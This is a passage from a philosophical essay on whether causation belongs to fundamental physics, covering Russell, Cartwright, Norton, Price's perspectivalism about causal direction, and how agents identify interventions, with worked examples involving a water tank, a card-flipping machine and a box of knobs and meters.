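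Now suppose that a hammer taps the second ball as the two collide and adds k = 0.5 metres per second to its speed, so that v = u + k. If we hold the arrival speed at 1, the second ball leaves at 1.5. If we hold the departure speed at 1, the first ball must have arrived at 0.5. Everyone would choose the first calculation, since a tap with a hammer doesn't change how fast a ball was already moving. But both calculations are consistent with the equation, so the reason for preferring the first must come from outside it.

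Many different things can kill a person, so a cause seems to fix its effect while the effect leaves its cause open. Russell replied that this asymmetry comes from describing the death vaguely and its cause precisely. If the cause is a dose of arsenic and the effect is the whole state of the world five minutes later, one cause is compatible with many effects. Eagle (2007) answers in *Pragmatic Causation* that ordinary causes and effects are local events, and that one local event may well guarantee another without being guaranteed by it. But Eagle also shows that such guarantees are rare. If Slim shoots at Bruce, Bruce may still live, because Slim may miss or Sharon may jump in the way. Excluding every such possibility brings back the problem of the surroundings.

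Russell accepted that ordinary causal claims are useful. He explained their success by what he called practically isolated systems, which behave in nearly the same way whatever is likely to be happening elsewhere. The planets, for example, would move almost as they do now if the distant stars were arranged differently. When A regularly causes B, the two form such a system, and Russell thought this was a matter of luck that depends on what the rest of the universe happens to contain. By 1927 he had softened his view. Ismael quotes him in *Causation in a Physical World* as describing the aim of physics as the discovery of "the causal skeleton of the world".

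In 1912, though, Russell blamed much of our belief in causes on a false comparison with the will. He thought we imagine a cause acting on its effect the way a decision moves a limb. Menzies and Price agree that the idea of a cause comes from agency, but they think this explains the concept, whereas Russell saw it as a reason to drop the concept.

### Later additions to the case

Few philosophers now want to give up the word "cause", but many accept the weaker neo-Russellian view that causal relations are real and useful, though absent from fundamental physics. Linford (2025), in *Without microphysical causation, just anything cannot begin to exist just anywhere*, traces two arguments for this view to Russell: that physical laws determine events in both directions of time, and that they relate whole regions rather than local events. A later argument appeals to events that the laws do not determine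 at all. Another, from Thomas Kuhn and Michael Redhead, is that in modern physics all motion is natural motion, which needs no cause.

Russell's point about past and future is that the laws determine both, so the state of a system at one time fixes its earlier and later states. Readers often take him to mean instead that the laws stay the same when time runs backwards. To see the difference, suppose a counter goes up by one every second. Its reading at any moment fixes all its earlier and later readings, but a film of the counter played backwards shows it going down, which violates its law. Experiments in particle physics indicate that some fundamental laws are not symmetric under time reversal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causation in physics explains. That is a problem for the claim about reversal, but not for Russell's. However, Russell's claim needs laws that determine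 the past and the future, and quantum mechanics may supply only probabilities.

Even Newtonian mechanics may leave some events undetermined. Norton (2003), in *Causation as Folk Science*, describes a particle at rest on top of a frictionless dome. The dome's shape gives a particle at distance r from the top, measured along the surface, an outward acceleration of √r, so Newton's second law becomes

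d²r/dt² = √r.

In one solution the particle stays at r = 0 forever. But for any time T, it can also stay at the top until T and then slide off according to r = (t − T)⁴/144. Differentiating this twice gives (t − T)²/12, which equals √r, so the motion obeys the law. Nothing happens at T to set the particle moving, and the theory gives no probability for when it will start to move.

Some philosophers reply that this is not a proper Newtonian system. The standard theorem that such equations have only one solution assumes a limit on how sharply forces vary with position (the Lipschitz condition), and the force, which varies as √r, breaks that limit at the top of the dome. Whether Newtonian mechanics is deterministic then depends on whether we count the condition as part of the theory. Either way, the dome is evidence only against the principle that every event has a cause. Value translation doesn't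 need that principle, because a tank can drive a gauge even if some other events have no cause.

In relativity, no influence travels faster than light, so an event can depend only on what lies in its past light cone, the region from which a light signal could have reached it. To predict with certainty how the billiard balls will be moving half a second from now, we would need to know the present state of everything within about 150,000 kilometres. In Newtonian physics, which sets no upper limit on speed, we would need to know the state of the whole universe.

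Physicists sometimes call the light cones the "causal structure" of spacetime. Eagle (2023), in *Causal Fictionalism*, points out that they settle only which events cannot be cause and effect, and that two events within reach of each other may have no causal connection. The geometry is also the same if we exchange the past and future halves of the cones, so they limit influence without giving it a direction. All observers agree about the light cones, however they are moving, so these limits are a part of causal structure that doesn't depend on standpoint. But the cones don't help with the tank and the gauge, since light can travel from either one to the other.

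### Strategies that work

In *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, Cartwright (1979) agreed with Russell that causal laws don't follow from laws of association, which state how often things go together and which, in her view, include the equations of physics. But she argued that we still need causal laws to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones. Her example was a letter from TIAA, a company that insured American college teachers. Its policyholders lived longer on average than the customers of commercial insurers, but TIAA conceded in the letter that buying a policy would not make her live longer. Giving up smoking, by contrast, is associated with a longer life and also helps people live longer.

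A closer look at the statistics might reveal the difference. Cartwright imagined a population in which smoking causes heart disease, but smokers also tend to exercise, which prevents it. Suppose half the population exercises, and 80% of exercisers smoke, compared with 20% of the rest.

| | Smokers with heart disease | Non-smokers with heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| People who exercise | 10% | 5% |
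| People who don't exercise | 50% | 40% |
| Everyone | 18% | 33% |

Smoking raises the risk in both groups, yet smokers as a whole have less heart disease because most of them exercise. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Cartwright's remedy is to hold the other causes fixed. Let K₁, K₂ and so on be the possible combinations of the other causes of an outcome G. Then doing S is an effective strategy for G if and only if

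Σⱼ P(G | S, Kⱼ) P(Kⱼ) > Σⱼ P(G | Kⱼ) P(Kⱼ).

If G is heart disease, the left side is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.30. The right side is 0.255, the rate in the whole population. So smoking is an effective way to get heart disease, although smokers have a lower rate of it than non-smokers.

The formula gives the right answer only if the Kⱼ include all the other causes and nothing else. The graduate school at Berkeley once rejected a larger proportion of women than of men. Most of the difference disappeared when researchers compared applicants department by department, because women had more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Cartwright argued that this defends the school against the charge of discrimination because applying to a crowded department causes rejection. If the difference had disappeared when researchers grouped applicants by roller-skating skill, nobody would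 have accepted that as a defence. The numbers could look the same in both cases, so we need causal knowledge to decide which grouping to use.

This gives another reason for step 2 of the argument from perspective. Even an agent whose goal isn't about causes needs interventional structure to choose its actions. Cartwright also concluded that causal laws are as objective as facts about which strategies work. For example, spraying oil on swamps stops malaria and burying contaminated blankets doesn't, whatever anyone believes or wants.

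That conclusion damages step 3 less than it seems to, because a strategy could work regardless of what anyone believes or wants and still be a strategy only for agents with a certain standpoint. For instance, nobody can spray a swamp to prevent last year's malaria, and Cartwright's examples don't show whether that is a fact about malaria or about agents like us.

### As real as caloric

According to *Causal Realism and the Laws of Nature*, the philosopher Hartry Field considered the conflict between Russell and Cartwright the central problem in the metaphysics of causation. Russell seems right about the equations of physics, but Cartwright also seems right about what we need in order to act.

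Norton's solution is to compare causes with caloric, the fluid that eighteenth-century chemists identified with heat. There is no such fluid, because heat is a form of energy and can turn into work. But when no heat turns into work, as when it travels along a metal bar, the energy behaves just as a conserved fluid would. Modern physics therefore explains why the old theory succeeds in those conditions. Norton thinks it can explain in the same way why the world often behaves as if causes governed it. He calls causal thinking a folk science, a rough and convenient substitute for a developed one, and says causes have a "derivative reality". They are not in the fundamental theory, but we don't freely invent them, because they appear only if the theory has quite particular properties.

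He also compares looking for causes to looking for images in clouds. Different people see different images, but once somebody points out a face, the others generally see it too, and the nose is a real bulge in the cloud. If causal patterns are like these images, two people who describe different ones needn't disagree, but Step 4 needs causal claims that really conflict.

Eagle doubts that physics alone can yield causes. For example, mosquito nets reduce malaria, and mechanics can explain why an isolated mosquito doesn't get through an isolated net. But real nets aren't isolated, and the laws allow countless ways for something outside to damage them. To dismiss these as unlikely, we need a probability distribution over what the surroundings contain, and Eagle argues that the laws don't supply one. Treating the distribution as an extra ingredient of reality would conflict with the idea that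 physics is complete. Ross and Spurrett's *Notions of Cause* (2007) reaches a conclusion close to Russell's, but rejects a form of reductionism he relied on, which they think science has since made implausible.

Eagle instead explores fictionalism, on which we keep using causal models because they help us choose what to do, without believing that the causal relations in them exist. Fictionalism doesn't clearly favour the argument from perspective. Agents with different purposes could find different fictions useful, but they can't make a fiction useful by adopting it. A model in which buried blankets stop malaria wouldn't protect anyone who relied on it. A fictionalist has to explain why some models help and others don't, and the explanation will probably involve the features of the world that Norton had in mind.

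### Causal reasoning within physics

The philosopher Mathias Frisch thinks that neo-Russellians misdescribe physics. In his book *Causal Reasoning in Physics*, he points out that working models rarely include the complete state of anything (reported in Blanchard's 2015 review of the book). Physicists who model the proton beam in the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, treat its bending magnets as large objects and leave out influences too weak to matter.

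Frisch also discusses how we know that a point of light in the sky comes from a star. To derive this from the laws of electrodynamics, we would need to know the present state of an enormous region. What we have is a set of observations from different times and places that agree with one another, and this would be an extraordinary coincidence if they had no common source. In the simplest case, two observations A and B are correlated, so that P(A & B) > P(A)P(B), but are independent given their common cause C:

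P(A & B | C) = P(A | C) P(B | C).

Physicists reasoned in a similar way when they concluded that two colliding black holes had produced the gravitational waves announced in 2016.

Blanchard accepts that causal reasoning is common in physics, but suggests that physicists may need it only because they don't know the exact initial conditions. If they knew these, they could put them into the equations and calculate the rest. This would keep causes out of the fundamental theory. But such ignorance would not distinguish one agent from another, since every agent that has to translate its goals is ignorant of nearly all the microscopic details.

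Frisch also makes a stronger claim, that a basic causal arrow from past to future best explains why the parts of a system usually start out uncorrelated and end up correlated. For example, waves leaving a radio antenna are finely coordinated with one another, but we never see coordinated waves converge on an antenna from all sides. Blanchard replies that the universe may simply have begun in a random state, and that a basic causal arrow needs explaining at least as much as the pattern does. Blanchard's objection seems fair, but both accept that the pattern exists. If the pattern can support the direction of causation, that direction has a basis outside the agent even without causes in the fundamental laws.

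### Not fundamental is not the same as observer-dependent

Even if the neo-Russellians are right that causation is absent from fundamental physics, it doesn't follow, as the argument from perspective requires, that causation depends on the agent's standpoint. Temperature is a counterexample. It doesn't appear in the laws for individual molecules, and a single molecule doesn't have one. Yet a cup of tea at 80°C cools in a room at 20°C whoever is watching, and an agent who thought the room was hotter would be mistaken. Temperature does leave out most of what the molecules are doing, but Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents implies that agents who use different hidden variables can still recover it.

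Other things absent from fundamental physics do depend on the observer. No basic law mentions what is nearby, for example, and what is nearby depends on where one stands. So Russell's case leaves open whether causation depends on the observer. Linford likewise lists the perspectival view as one option for neo-Russellians, alongside views on which causation reduces to microscopic facts or emerges from them. Jovanović and Lazarević (2025) doubt that the absence of causes from physics even shows that the notion of a cause is defective.

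Russell's case narrows down where causal structure could come from. If the fundamental laws relate only complete states, and do so in both directions, then the local variables and the direction of influence must have some other source. That source could still be physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that some philosophers deny that physics consists only of laws, because initial conditions can also have general features, such as the randomness Frisch describes. The argument from perspective needs the further premise that the agent supplies some of this structure, and that different agents may supply it differently.

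### Restating a goal in terms of particles

Suppose an agent wants the gauge to show the level of the water tank, and then adopts a model that uses only fundamental physics. The model contains the microscopic state m of all the particles and equations that turn m into a later state τ(m), but not the tank level L or the gauge reading G. The agent has to recover L and G by coarse-graining, which means grouping microscopic states that differ only in details the agent ignores. One group contains every state in which the tank is full, and another contains every state in which the gauge reads full.

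Many microscopic states count as "full", and in a few of them something is about to break the gauge. To work out what would happen if somebody filled the tank, the agent must therefore give each of these states a weight w(m), with the weights adding up to 1. Then

P(G = full | do(L = full)) = the sum of w(m) over those states m for which the gauge reads full in τ(m).

The laws determine τ, but not the weights or the groups. For a gauge that works properly, most reasonable weights should give nearly the same result, because the troublesome states are rare.

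The choice of groups matters more. If the agent groups states by how much water the tank holds, it finds that the gauge responds, but if it groups them by whether the number of water molecules is odd or even, it finds that the gauge doesn't. These findings are compatible, and Ismael holds that whether one variable affects another is a factual question once we have specified the variables and the context. But the owner cares about the amount of water, and nothing in the equations makes that grouping special.

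Linford describes a similar case inside a brain. Two neural circuits each embody an intention to perform the same action, but a scientist has prevented one of them from affecting the action. Only the other circuit explains why the person acts. In the microscopic physics, however, the action depends on the complete earlier state, including both circuits, and the difference between them appears only after coarse-graining.

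Much of value translation depends on who or what fixes the grain. An agent's senses, abilities and goals could all affect which details it ignores, but the world might also favour some groupings over others. The amount of water in a tank is useful for predicting what the gauge will do, even if one knows little else, while whether the number of molecules is odd or even helps predict almost nothing. If differences like this, which resemble Russell's practical isolation, fix the grain, agents with quite different goals could arrive at the same variables, and those variables could belong to a canonical target.

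A model of all the particles in the universe also includes the agent, so nobody is outside it to intervene. Pearl concluded that in such a model "causality disappears because interventions disappear". Frisch replies that we can still intervene on paper, using Pearl's do-operator. Blanchard objects that no physical manipulation corresponds to an intervention on paper. Such an intervention may still be enough to translate a goal, since the agent only needs to work out what its old causal claims mean in the new model. But a single law for all the particles has no separate mechanism for the tank, so the agent must first divide the world into parts.

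The calculation above also depends on a choice of direction. It starts from a full tank and runs the equations forwards. Running them backwards from the same states gives earlier gauge readings that may differ from the actual ones, as if filling the tank today had changed yesterday's reading. The equations do not rule out that result.

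## How causal direction depends on an agent's place in time

Nobody fills a tank today to change what its gauge read yesterday. The equations don't rule the attempt out, so something else must explain why it would be pointless. Russell attributed our belief that we can affect only the future to "the accident that memory works backward and not forward", a phrase Price (2023) quotes in *Time for Pragmatism*. Price has built a theory around a similar thought. In *Causal Perspectivalism*, Price (2005) argues that creatures in different circumstances from ours would apply the same causal concepts to different things, and that the relevant circumstances are those of an agent deliberating about what to do. His main example is the direction of causation.

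### Two answers that explain too little

In the eighteenth century, David Hume defined a cause as the earlier of two neighbouring events whose kinds regularly go together, so causes come before their effects by definition. Price and Weslake, in *The Time-Asymmetry of Causation*, object that this doesn't explain how people act. Suppose a lottery was drawn yesterday but the result hasn't been announced. It seems absurd for a ticket holder to do something now to make a win more likely. Hume's definition implies that the draw can't be an effect of what she does now, but only because the draw came first. If some present action did guarantee a win in yesterday's draw, she would have good reason to perform it, whatever we called the connection. Price and Weslake conclude that an account of causal direction should also explain why people act for the sake of later events and not earlier ones. They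 call this the practical relevance constraint.

The opposite extreme, which Price and Weslake call hyperrealism, is the view that the world contains a causal arrow in addition to its physics. They point out that the same physics could then have come with the arrow reversed, so no evidence would reveal which way it points. It is also hard to see why a ticket holder should care about the arrow.

They see two better strategies. One is to look for a physical asymmetry, such as the growth of entropy, that lines up with causal direction and matters to people making decisions. The other is to treat cause and effect like the left and right sides of a street, where the asymmetry comes from the position of the person describing a symmetrical scene. Price takes the second approach.

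### What a deliberator holds fixed

Price's model of deliberation divides facts into those the agent can settle by choosing and those she can't. The owner of the water tank, for example, is deciding at noon whether to open a valve.

- Her direct options are the matters she takes to be under her immediate control, such as the position of the valve.
- Her indirect options are the ends she thinks she can achieve by choosing well among the direct ones, such as the level in the tank this evening.
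- Her fixtures are all the facts that she does not treat as a matter of choice in this deliberation, such as last year's rainfall.
- The known facts are those she takes herself to know while she deliberates, such as this morning's level if she has checked it.
- The knowable facts are the known ones together with any she could in principle find out before choosing, such as the reading on a gauge in the shed.

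Anything an agent knows or could know before deciding is a fixture, so it cannot also be up for decision. Suppose the owner could find out at noon that the tank will be full this evening, and could also decide at noon whether it will be. If she then decided to drain it, what she had found out would be false, so she never knew it. If she could not decide to drain it, the evening level was never one of her options. As Price puts it, "Control trumps a claim to knowledge". This applies only to the person deciding, so a neighbour who knows her habits may predict the evening level with complete confidence.

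In this model, to intervene is to fix something that was not already fixed. At noon the valve's position is an option, but once she has turned the valve, its position is a fixture for her later decisions. To imagine intervening on something she would normally take as given, she first has to unfix it. For example, to ask what a wetter year would have done to the tank, she has to stop treating the rainfall as a fixture, treat it as if it were hers to choose, and then fix it at a new value. Pearl's do-operator follows much the same pattern. Deleting the arrows into a variable frees it from whatever normally determines it, and the modeller then picks its value.

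These definitions refer to what the agent can know before choosing, not to the past or the future, and Price specifies that "before" means earlier in the agent's own personal time. The past is among our fixtures because our memories and records are of the past. An agent with records of a different part of history would have different fixtures.

### Which correlations survive a choice

Many past facts are unknown to us, and we still don't try to bring them about, so the model has to explain more than the difference between what we know and what we don't. In *The practical arrow*, Price imagines that people who grew up in Berlin tend to crave a particular kind of doughnut. As with Coco's chocolate, the choice is evidence about the past only for an onlooker. It would make no sense for a woman to choose that doughnut in order to have grown up in Berlin, even if she had forgotten where she spent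 her childhood.

To find out whether the childhood causes the craving or the craving causes the childhood, Price asks what happens when an agent produces each of them. If parents choose to raise a child in Berlin, the child reliably develops the craving later. If an experimenter induces the craving in an adult, the experimenter's action replaces whatever usually leads to it, so there is no longer any reason to expect that the adult had a Berlin childhood. By this test the childhood causes the craving, because the correlation holds only when the agent produces the childhood.

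Price explains causal direction by the fact that we deliberate before we act. A choice disrupts the usual connections between an action and what comes before it, but leaves the connections to what comes after intact. He thinks Ismael's account of our power over the future leaves this out. Physics lets us use the present as evidence about both the future and the past, so evidence alone can't explain why we act only for the sake of the future. The explanation also has to include the agent's own orientation in time. An agent who deliberated after its actions, in our time order, would disrupt the connections that we preserve.

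### One law and two directions

A very small world is enough to show the effect. A card is black on one side and white on the other, and a machine turns it over once between time 1 and time 2. If 0 stands for black and 1 for white, the law is

x₂ = 1 − x₁,

which we can rewrite as x₁ = 1 − x₂. A film of the machine played backwards obeys the same law.

Ann is an agent like us. By the time she can do anything about the card at time 2, she can already know its colour at time 1. If she wants it to be white at time 2, she puts it in the machine black side up. The colour at time 1 is her direct option and the colour at time 2 her indirect one, so she regards the colour at time 1 as the cause.

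Ben comes from a region where entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, grows in the opposite direction. He remembers what Ann calls the future and plans for what she calls the past. By the point in his life when he can do anything about the card at time 1, he can already know its colour at time 2. If he wants it white at time 1, he makes it black at time 2.

| | Ann, who remembers earlier times | Ben, who remembers later times |
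|---|---|---|
| Sets the colour at time 1 | Colour at time 2 changes | Colour at time 2 stays as it was |
| Sets the colour at time 2 | Colour at time 1 stays as it was | Colour at time 1 changes |

Suppose they look at the record of one run in which the card was black at time 1, a hand gave it an extra turn, and it was black at time 2. Ann holds the colour at time 1 fixed and concludes that without the hand the card would have been white at time 2. Ben holds the colour at time 2 fixed and concludes that it would have been white at time 1. The law requires only that the two colours differ when nobody interferes, and either change satisfies this. Ann and Ben accept the same law and history but disagree about what the hand did.

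The argument from perspective also needs this sort of disagreement about the tank and its gauge. With the float gauge, the level at noon determines the reading a minute later. With the dial and pump, the dial's position at noon determines the level a minute later. Ann wants a reading that responds to the tank, so she keeps the float gauge and removes the dial. But if Ben changes the level at a minute past noon, the dial's position at noon changes with it. For him the dial responds to the tank, so he would remove the float gauge instead.

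### Foreigners and intelligent trees

Price compares causation to being a foreigner. People on the other side of a border use the word "foreigner" with the same meaning as we do, but they apply it to us, and it would be hard to maintain that they are wrong. Yet foreigners are real, and people can be mistaken about who is one, for example by misreading a passport. On this comparison, Ann can also be wrong about causes. If she thought that the colour at time 1 made no difference to the colour at time 2, an experiment would show that she was mistaken, and Ben's existence would not make her belief true.

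Price calls a difference over a word like this intramodal if the two people belong to different groups. He calls it extramodal if one of them belongs to no group, such as a remote descendant of ours who lives in a world without tribes or borders and has no use for the word. Ann and Ben differ intramodally, because both are agents but they face opposite ways in time. Both differ extramodally from a being that never acts.

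As an example of such a being, Price adapts the angels in Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire*. Each sits on a Berliner's shoulder and tries to predict what that person will do, without wanting or deciding anything. A prediction may even unsettle the Berliner and so make itself false, but this doesn't make the angel an agent. To an angel, the doughnut and the childhood are each a sign of the other, and neither is for the sake of the other.

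Michael Dummett, who invented the intelligent trees that Menzies and Price borrowed in 1993, viewed them differently. He imagined them watching a world that runs like ours in reverse. A sapling shrinks into a pip, an apple forms around it, and the apple rolls along the ground and rises to attach to a branch. Nothing that happens before the apple starts rolling explains why it rolls at that moment or in that direction, so the trees would learn to explain events by what comes after them. Dummett agreed that the full concept of a cause depends on agency, but he thought that the asymmetry is in nature and that even a mere observer would discover it. Unlike the apple's history, the card's looks equally sensible in both directions, so it gives the trees no asymmetry to discover.

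### What Price changed after 1993

Price now thinks the 1993 paper overlooked agents like Ben. Ben may be exactly as powerful as Ann, but reasoning by analogy, which was supposed to lead all agents to the same causes, only makes the two disagree more. Ann infers from her experiments that causes everywhere precede their effects in her order of time, while Ben infers from his that causes everywhere follow their effects in that same order.

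Price also thinks his model brings the point "down to earth". In the model, causal judgments depend on what agents can know before they act and what they take to be under their control, both of which vary in ordinary life too. In the case of the patient who dies for lack of antibiotics, we normally count the distant stranger's movements among the fixtures. Someone who saw a visit from the stranger as a serious possibility would count it among the options, and might name the stranger's absence as a cause.

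This difference is much smaller than the one between Ann and Ben. Moving the stranger from the fixtures to the options adds a cause to the list, but it doesn't turn any effect into a cause. Price is right that the model covers both cases, but that doesn't show that the familiar case makes the strange one more credible.

### Whether causal relations hold regardless of us

Price accepts Woodward's point that causal relations don't depend on anyone exploiting them, but denies that this settles the matter. Woodward explains the concept of causation by pointing to situations in which "we could manipulate" one thing by manipulating another, and Price argues that the word "we" can't be dropped from that explanation. If we had been like Ben, the same procedure would have led us to the same relation in the opposite direction.

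Ann and Ben can both meet Woodward's requirement that causal claims hold independently of anyone's existence and abilities. Ann can truthfully say that the colour at time 1 would have made a difference to the colour at time 2 even if she had never been born. Ben can truthfully say that the colour at time 2 would have made a difference to the colour at time 1 even if he had never been born. The requirement therefore can't be used to decide between the two directions.

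Woodward also asks why we would have evolved to project causes onto a world that contains only correlations, since doing so seems like wasted effort. Price answers that words such as "here" and "now" also reflect the speaker's position, and nobody thinks they are wasteful. A walker with a perfect map still needs to know where she is on it to find her way home. Similarly, a deliberating agent needs to know which parts of history are open to her.

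Price and Liu trace the disagreement to a question modelled on Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious or whether it is pious because they love it. Their question is whether it is rational to do A to achieve B because A causes B, or whether A causes B because it is rational to do A to achieve B. The second answer immediately satisfies the practical relevance constraint. It has more trouble with Cartwright's example of spraying oil on swamps, where it seems natural to say that spraying is rational because of something the oil does to the mosquitoes. Price can accept that the swamp contains a pattern that makes the strategy work, but he denies that the pattern has a direction in itself.

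### A region with two entrances

Price argues that causal claims about places where nobody will ever intervene are a problem for the view that causal direction is independent of agents. Suppose we could reach a distant region only through two wormholes, which are hypothetical tunnels through spacetime. If we sent one of two matching clocks through each, they would come out running in opposite directions of time, and nothing would mark either as the correct one. If the card machine were in that region, a traveller who used one wormhole could control the colour at time 2 by setting the colour at time 1, and a traveller who used the other could do the reverse.

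Price thinks this leaves Woodward with a dilemma. Woodward can extend causal claims to remote places as Price does, by asking what agents like us could do there, but then there is no single answer about the direction of causation in this region. Or he can hold that causation in the region has a direction of its own, but then he has to admit that we might never find out what it is, and we might even start to wonder about the direction of causation in neighbouring galaxies.

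Price compares the case to asking whether it is now night at some spot on a distant planet. People once thought that the world itself determined which events were simultaneous with "now, here", and so that this question had a definite answer. Relativity showed that the question is incomplete until somebody specifies a frame of reference. Those who believe in an objective present can't answer it any better than those who don't, unless they posit a fact that nobody could detect.

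The dilemma works well against hyperrealism but less well against someone who identifies causal direction with a physical asymmetry. She could determine the direction in the remote region by measuring how entropy changes there, whichever wormhole she had used. If entropy there didn't change consistently in either direction, she could say that causation has no direction in that region but still has one here. Neither answer leads to scepticism. Price does better to ask her why a traveller planning what to do should care about the local entropy gradient if the traveller's own memories and choices run against it.

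He answers that question with an example set in a virtual environment. Suppose people like us play a game whose world runs thermodynamically backwards, so that broken glasses reassemble themselves. When a player presses a key, she changes only frames she hasn't seen yet. Her power to affect things follows her own direction in time, although the game's entropy gradient points the other way. The example neatly separates two directions that normally coincide, but the computer running the game belongs to the player's world and stores records in the same time direction as she does. Someone who thinks causal direction comes from a physical asymmetry can therefore say that the entropy gradient of that wider world, rather than the player's viewpoint, explains what the key does.

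### Whether the statistics take sides

Williams (2022), in *The fate of causal structure under time reversal*, reports an argument by Farr that develops Dummett's suspicion about the apples. Causal graphs normally satisfy the causal Markov condition, which means that once we know a variable's direct causes, the variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect. Farr points out that if we reverse the arrows of a graph that satisfies this condition, the new graph usually won't satisfy it.

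Suppose the tank drives two float gauges, each of which agrees with the level 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The gauges then agree with each other 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. If we reverse both arrows, the gauges jointly drive the tank and nothing drives the gauges. The condition now implies that the gauges are independent, so they should agree only half the time. The records contradict this whichever way we play the film. Farr concludes that causal direction stays the same when time is reversed. Ben could reverse the arrow for one gauge without contradicting any data, but with two gauges he has to add something, such as a hidden common source for both readings.

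Physicists find it natural that the state of a photon travelling between two polarizing filters depends on the filter it has already passed, and very odd that it might depend on the one it is about to meet. In *A Neglected Route to Realism about Quantum Mechanics*, Price argues that the oddness largely reflects our own asymmetry in time, and that letting particles' states depend on future measurements would help explain some puzzling correlations between distant particles. But if causal direction isn't objective, it is unclear what "backward causation" could mean. Price replies that the pattern of correlations is objective. To agents like us, one sort of pattern looks as if it contains only forward causation, and another looks like a mixture of forward and backward.

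Price can therefore accept everything Farr says about the two gauges and deny that the statistical pattern is what we mean by causal direction. But Ann and Ben then seem less like people on two sides of a border. Nothing about a border makes the people on one side more foreign than those on the other, whereas most things in Ann's region, unlike the card, have a structure that fits her arrows more simply than Ben's. In Ben's region, the structure would presumably fit his arrows more simply. If so, an outside observer could tell whose arrows fit a given region better.

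Williams's own objection is that worlds with falling entropy are too fragile for us to judge what causes what in them. A film of the opening shot in a game of pool, played backwards, shows scattered balls rolling together into a triangle. If someone nudged one ball slightly on the way, the triangle would not form. A similar nudge in the ordinary game changes where the balls end up, but they still scatter. Only a tiny fraction of the microscopic states that look alike on a large scale lead to lower entropy, so almost any disturbance puts the system into a state from which entropy rises. A slight change in the strength of the forces would have the same result. Williams therefore rejects Price's assumption that a world with falling entropy needs no more fine-tuning than ours. He concludes that either such worlds contain no causal relations or we cannot reliably apply our causal concepts to them,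 and he favours the second, more cautious conclusion.

A defender of Price could reply that the fragility depends on following the disturbed balls in our direction of time. Ben would follow the balls he disturbs in his own direction, in which they scatter as they do for us, so he would find his world as robust as we find ours. But Williams's point still limits what Ann and Ben could do together. If Ann entered Ben's region and moved a single ball, entropy around it would probably start to rise in her direction, and the orderly processes that Ben's memory and planning depend on would begin to fail.

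### Agency without perspectivalism

In *Pragmatist Realism about Causation*, DeWitt (2026) keeps Price's connection between causation and practice but argues that his positive case for perspectivalism rests on an unacceptable premise. Drawing on Woodward, DeWitt proposes instead that human concerns and practices help us identify causes, while the causal relation itself is objective and doesn't depend on any agent's perspective. DeWitt holds that this position survives Price's criticisms of Woodward and is compatible with Ismael's perspectivalism.

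In *Perspectivism with Objetivity, Causal and Temporal*, Liz and Vázquez (2018) treat perspectives as objective by separating them from the subjects who can adopt them. The view from a mountain top depends on a location, but it was available before anyone climbed the mountain. On their approach, Ben's causal direction could be a real feature of the world even if no agent like Ben ever exists. That would make it easier to take reversed agents seriously, but it would also weaken the step from "depends on a perspective" to "depends on the agent".

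### How much a reversed agent can prove

Price's model is good evidence for step 3 of the argument from perspective on one point, because, without assuming a direction in the laws, it shows how an agent's memory and control could settle which of two connected events counts as the cause. It doesn't show that the connections vary with the agent. Ann and Ben disagree about whether the card's colour at one time causes its colour at the other or the reverse, but they agree that the two colours depend on each other and that neither depends on the colour of another card across the room.

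That disagreement also follows a simple rule. Reisach, Suárez and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case For Time in Causal DAGs* that if causes precede effects, causal relationships are relative to an order of time, and a causal graph without one is ambiguous. Once Ann has labelled her graph of the card with her order of time, Ben can see how to convert it into his own without guessing what she wanted from the gauge.

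Step 4 needs agents who differ in standpoint without either being mistaken. Ann and Ben are a convincing pair in a world as bare as the card's, because no fact about the card seems to favour either of them. But nobody has met an agent like Ben. Every known agent, whether a person, an animal or a machine, stores records of the same past and acts on the same future, so no two of them disagree about causal direction because of a difference in standpoint. Whether Ben matters depends on what we require of a canonical target. If every adequate model that any possible agent might hold has to share the target, the mere possibility of Ben is enough to exclude causal direction. If the target only has to serve agents who can observe the same tank and pass goals to one another, Ben is no obstacle, since he probably could not survive near the tank long enough to receive a goal.

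For agents of that kind, the argument has to rely on the other parts of Price's model. Two agents who remember the same morning can still differ in what they can find out before noon and which valves they can reach.

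## How causal arrows depend on an agent's variables and actions

Agents who can reach different valves may draw opposite causal arrows between the same two quantities, even if they agree about the direction of time. The earlier agents who could reach only the tank or only the gauge didn't disagree in this way, because each knew which one it was changing. But for many quantities that people care about, such as a country's output or the way somebody lives, it is unclear what would count as changing only that quantity.

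### A box of knobs and meters

Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe a sealed box with n meters on the front, showing voltages X₁ to Xₙ, and n knobs. We want to know which voltages affect which. We could turn knob 1, which changes X₁, and watch the other meters, but a wire may also run from knob 1 straight to X₂. To tell that wire's effect from the effect of X₁, we would already need to know which voltages X₁ affects, which is what we were trying to find out.

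Janzing and Garrido Mejia doubt that opening the box and following the wires is a general solution, because tracing a wire from a knob to a voltage is no easier than tracing one between two voltages. This method also fails for some boxes. In a second example, the box contains a mechanism of arms and hinges that can move in four independent ways. We could describe its state by two angles and the height and horizontal position of one hinge, or we could use different angles and a different hinge. Whether a knob changes one of the four quantities or several depends on which description we choose.

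Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show what happens if we test a causal model circularly, using the model itself to decide which actions count as interventions on which variables. In their opening dialogue, Sofia believes that A causes B, and predicts that setting B to 5 won't change A. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and she accepts his next attempt only because this time A doesn't change. Somebody who thought that B causes A could have rejected that attempt for a similar reason. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if we recognise interventions in this way, every causal model that gives the correct joint distribution of the variables when nobody intervenes also passes every experimental test.

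They also prove that any rule for recognising interventions has this defect if it meets four reasonable requirements:

- An action counts as an intervention if its results are exactly those the model predicts for that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the model covers.
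- An action that creates new dependencies between the variables doesn't count as an intervention.

Anyone who wants experiments to test causal claims must therefore give up one of these.

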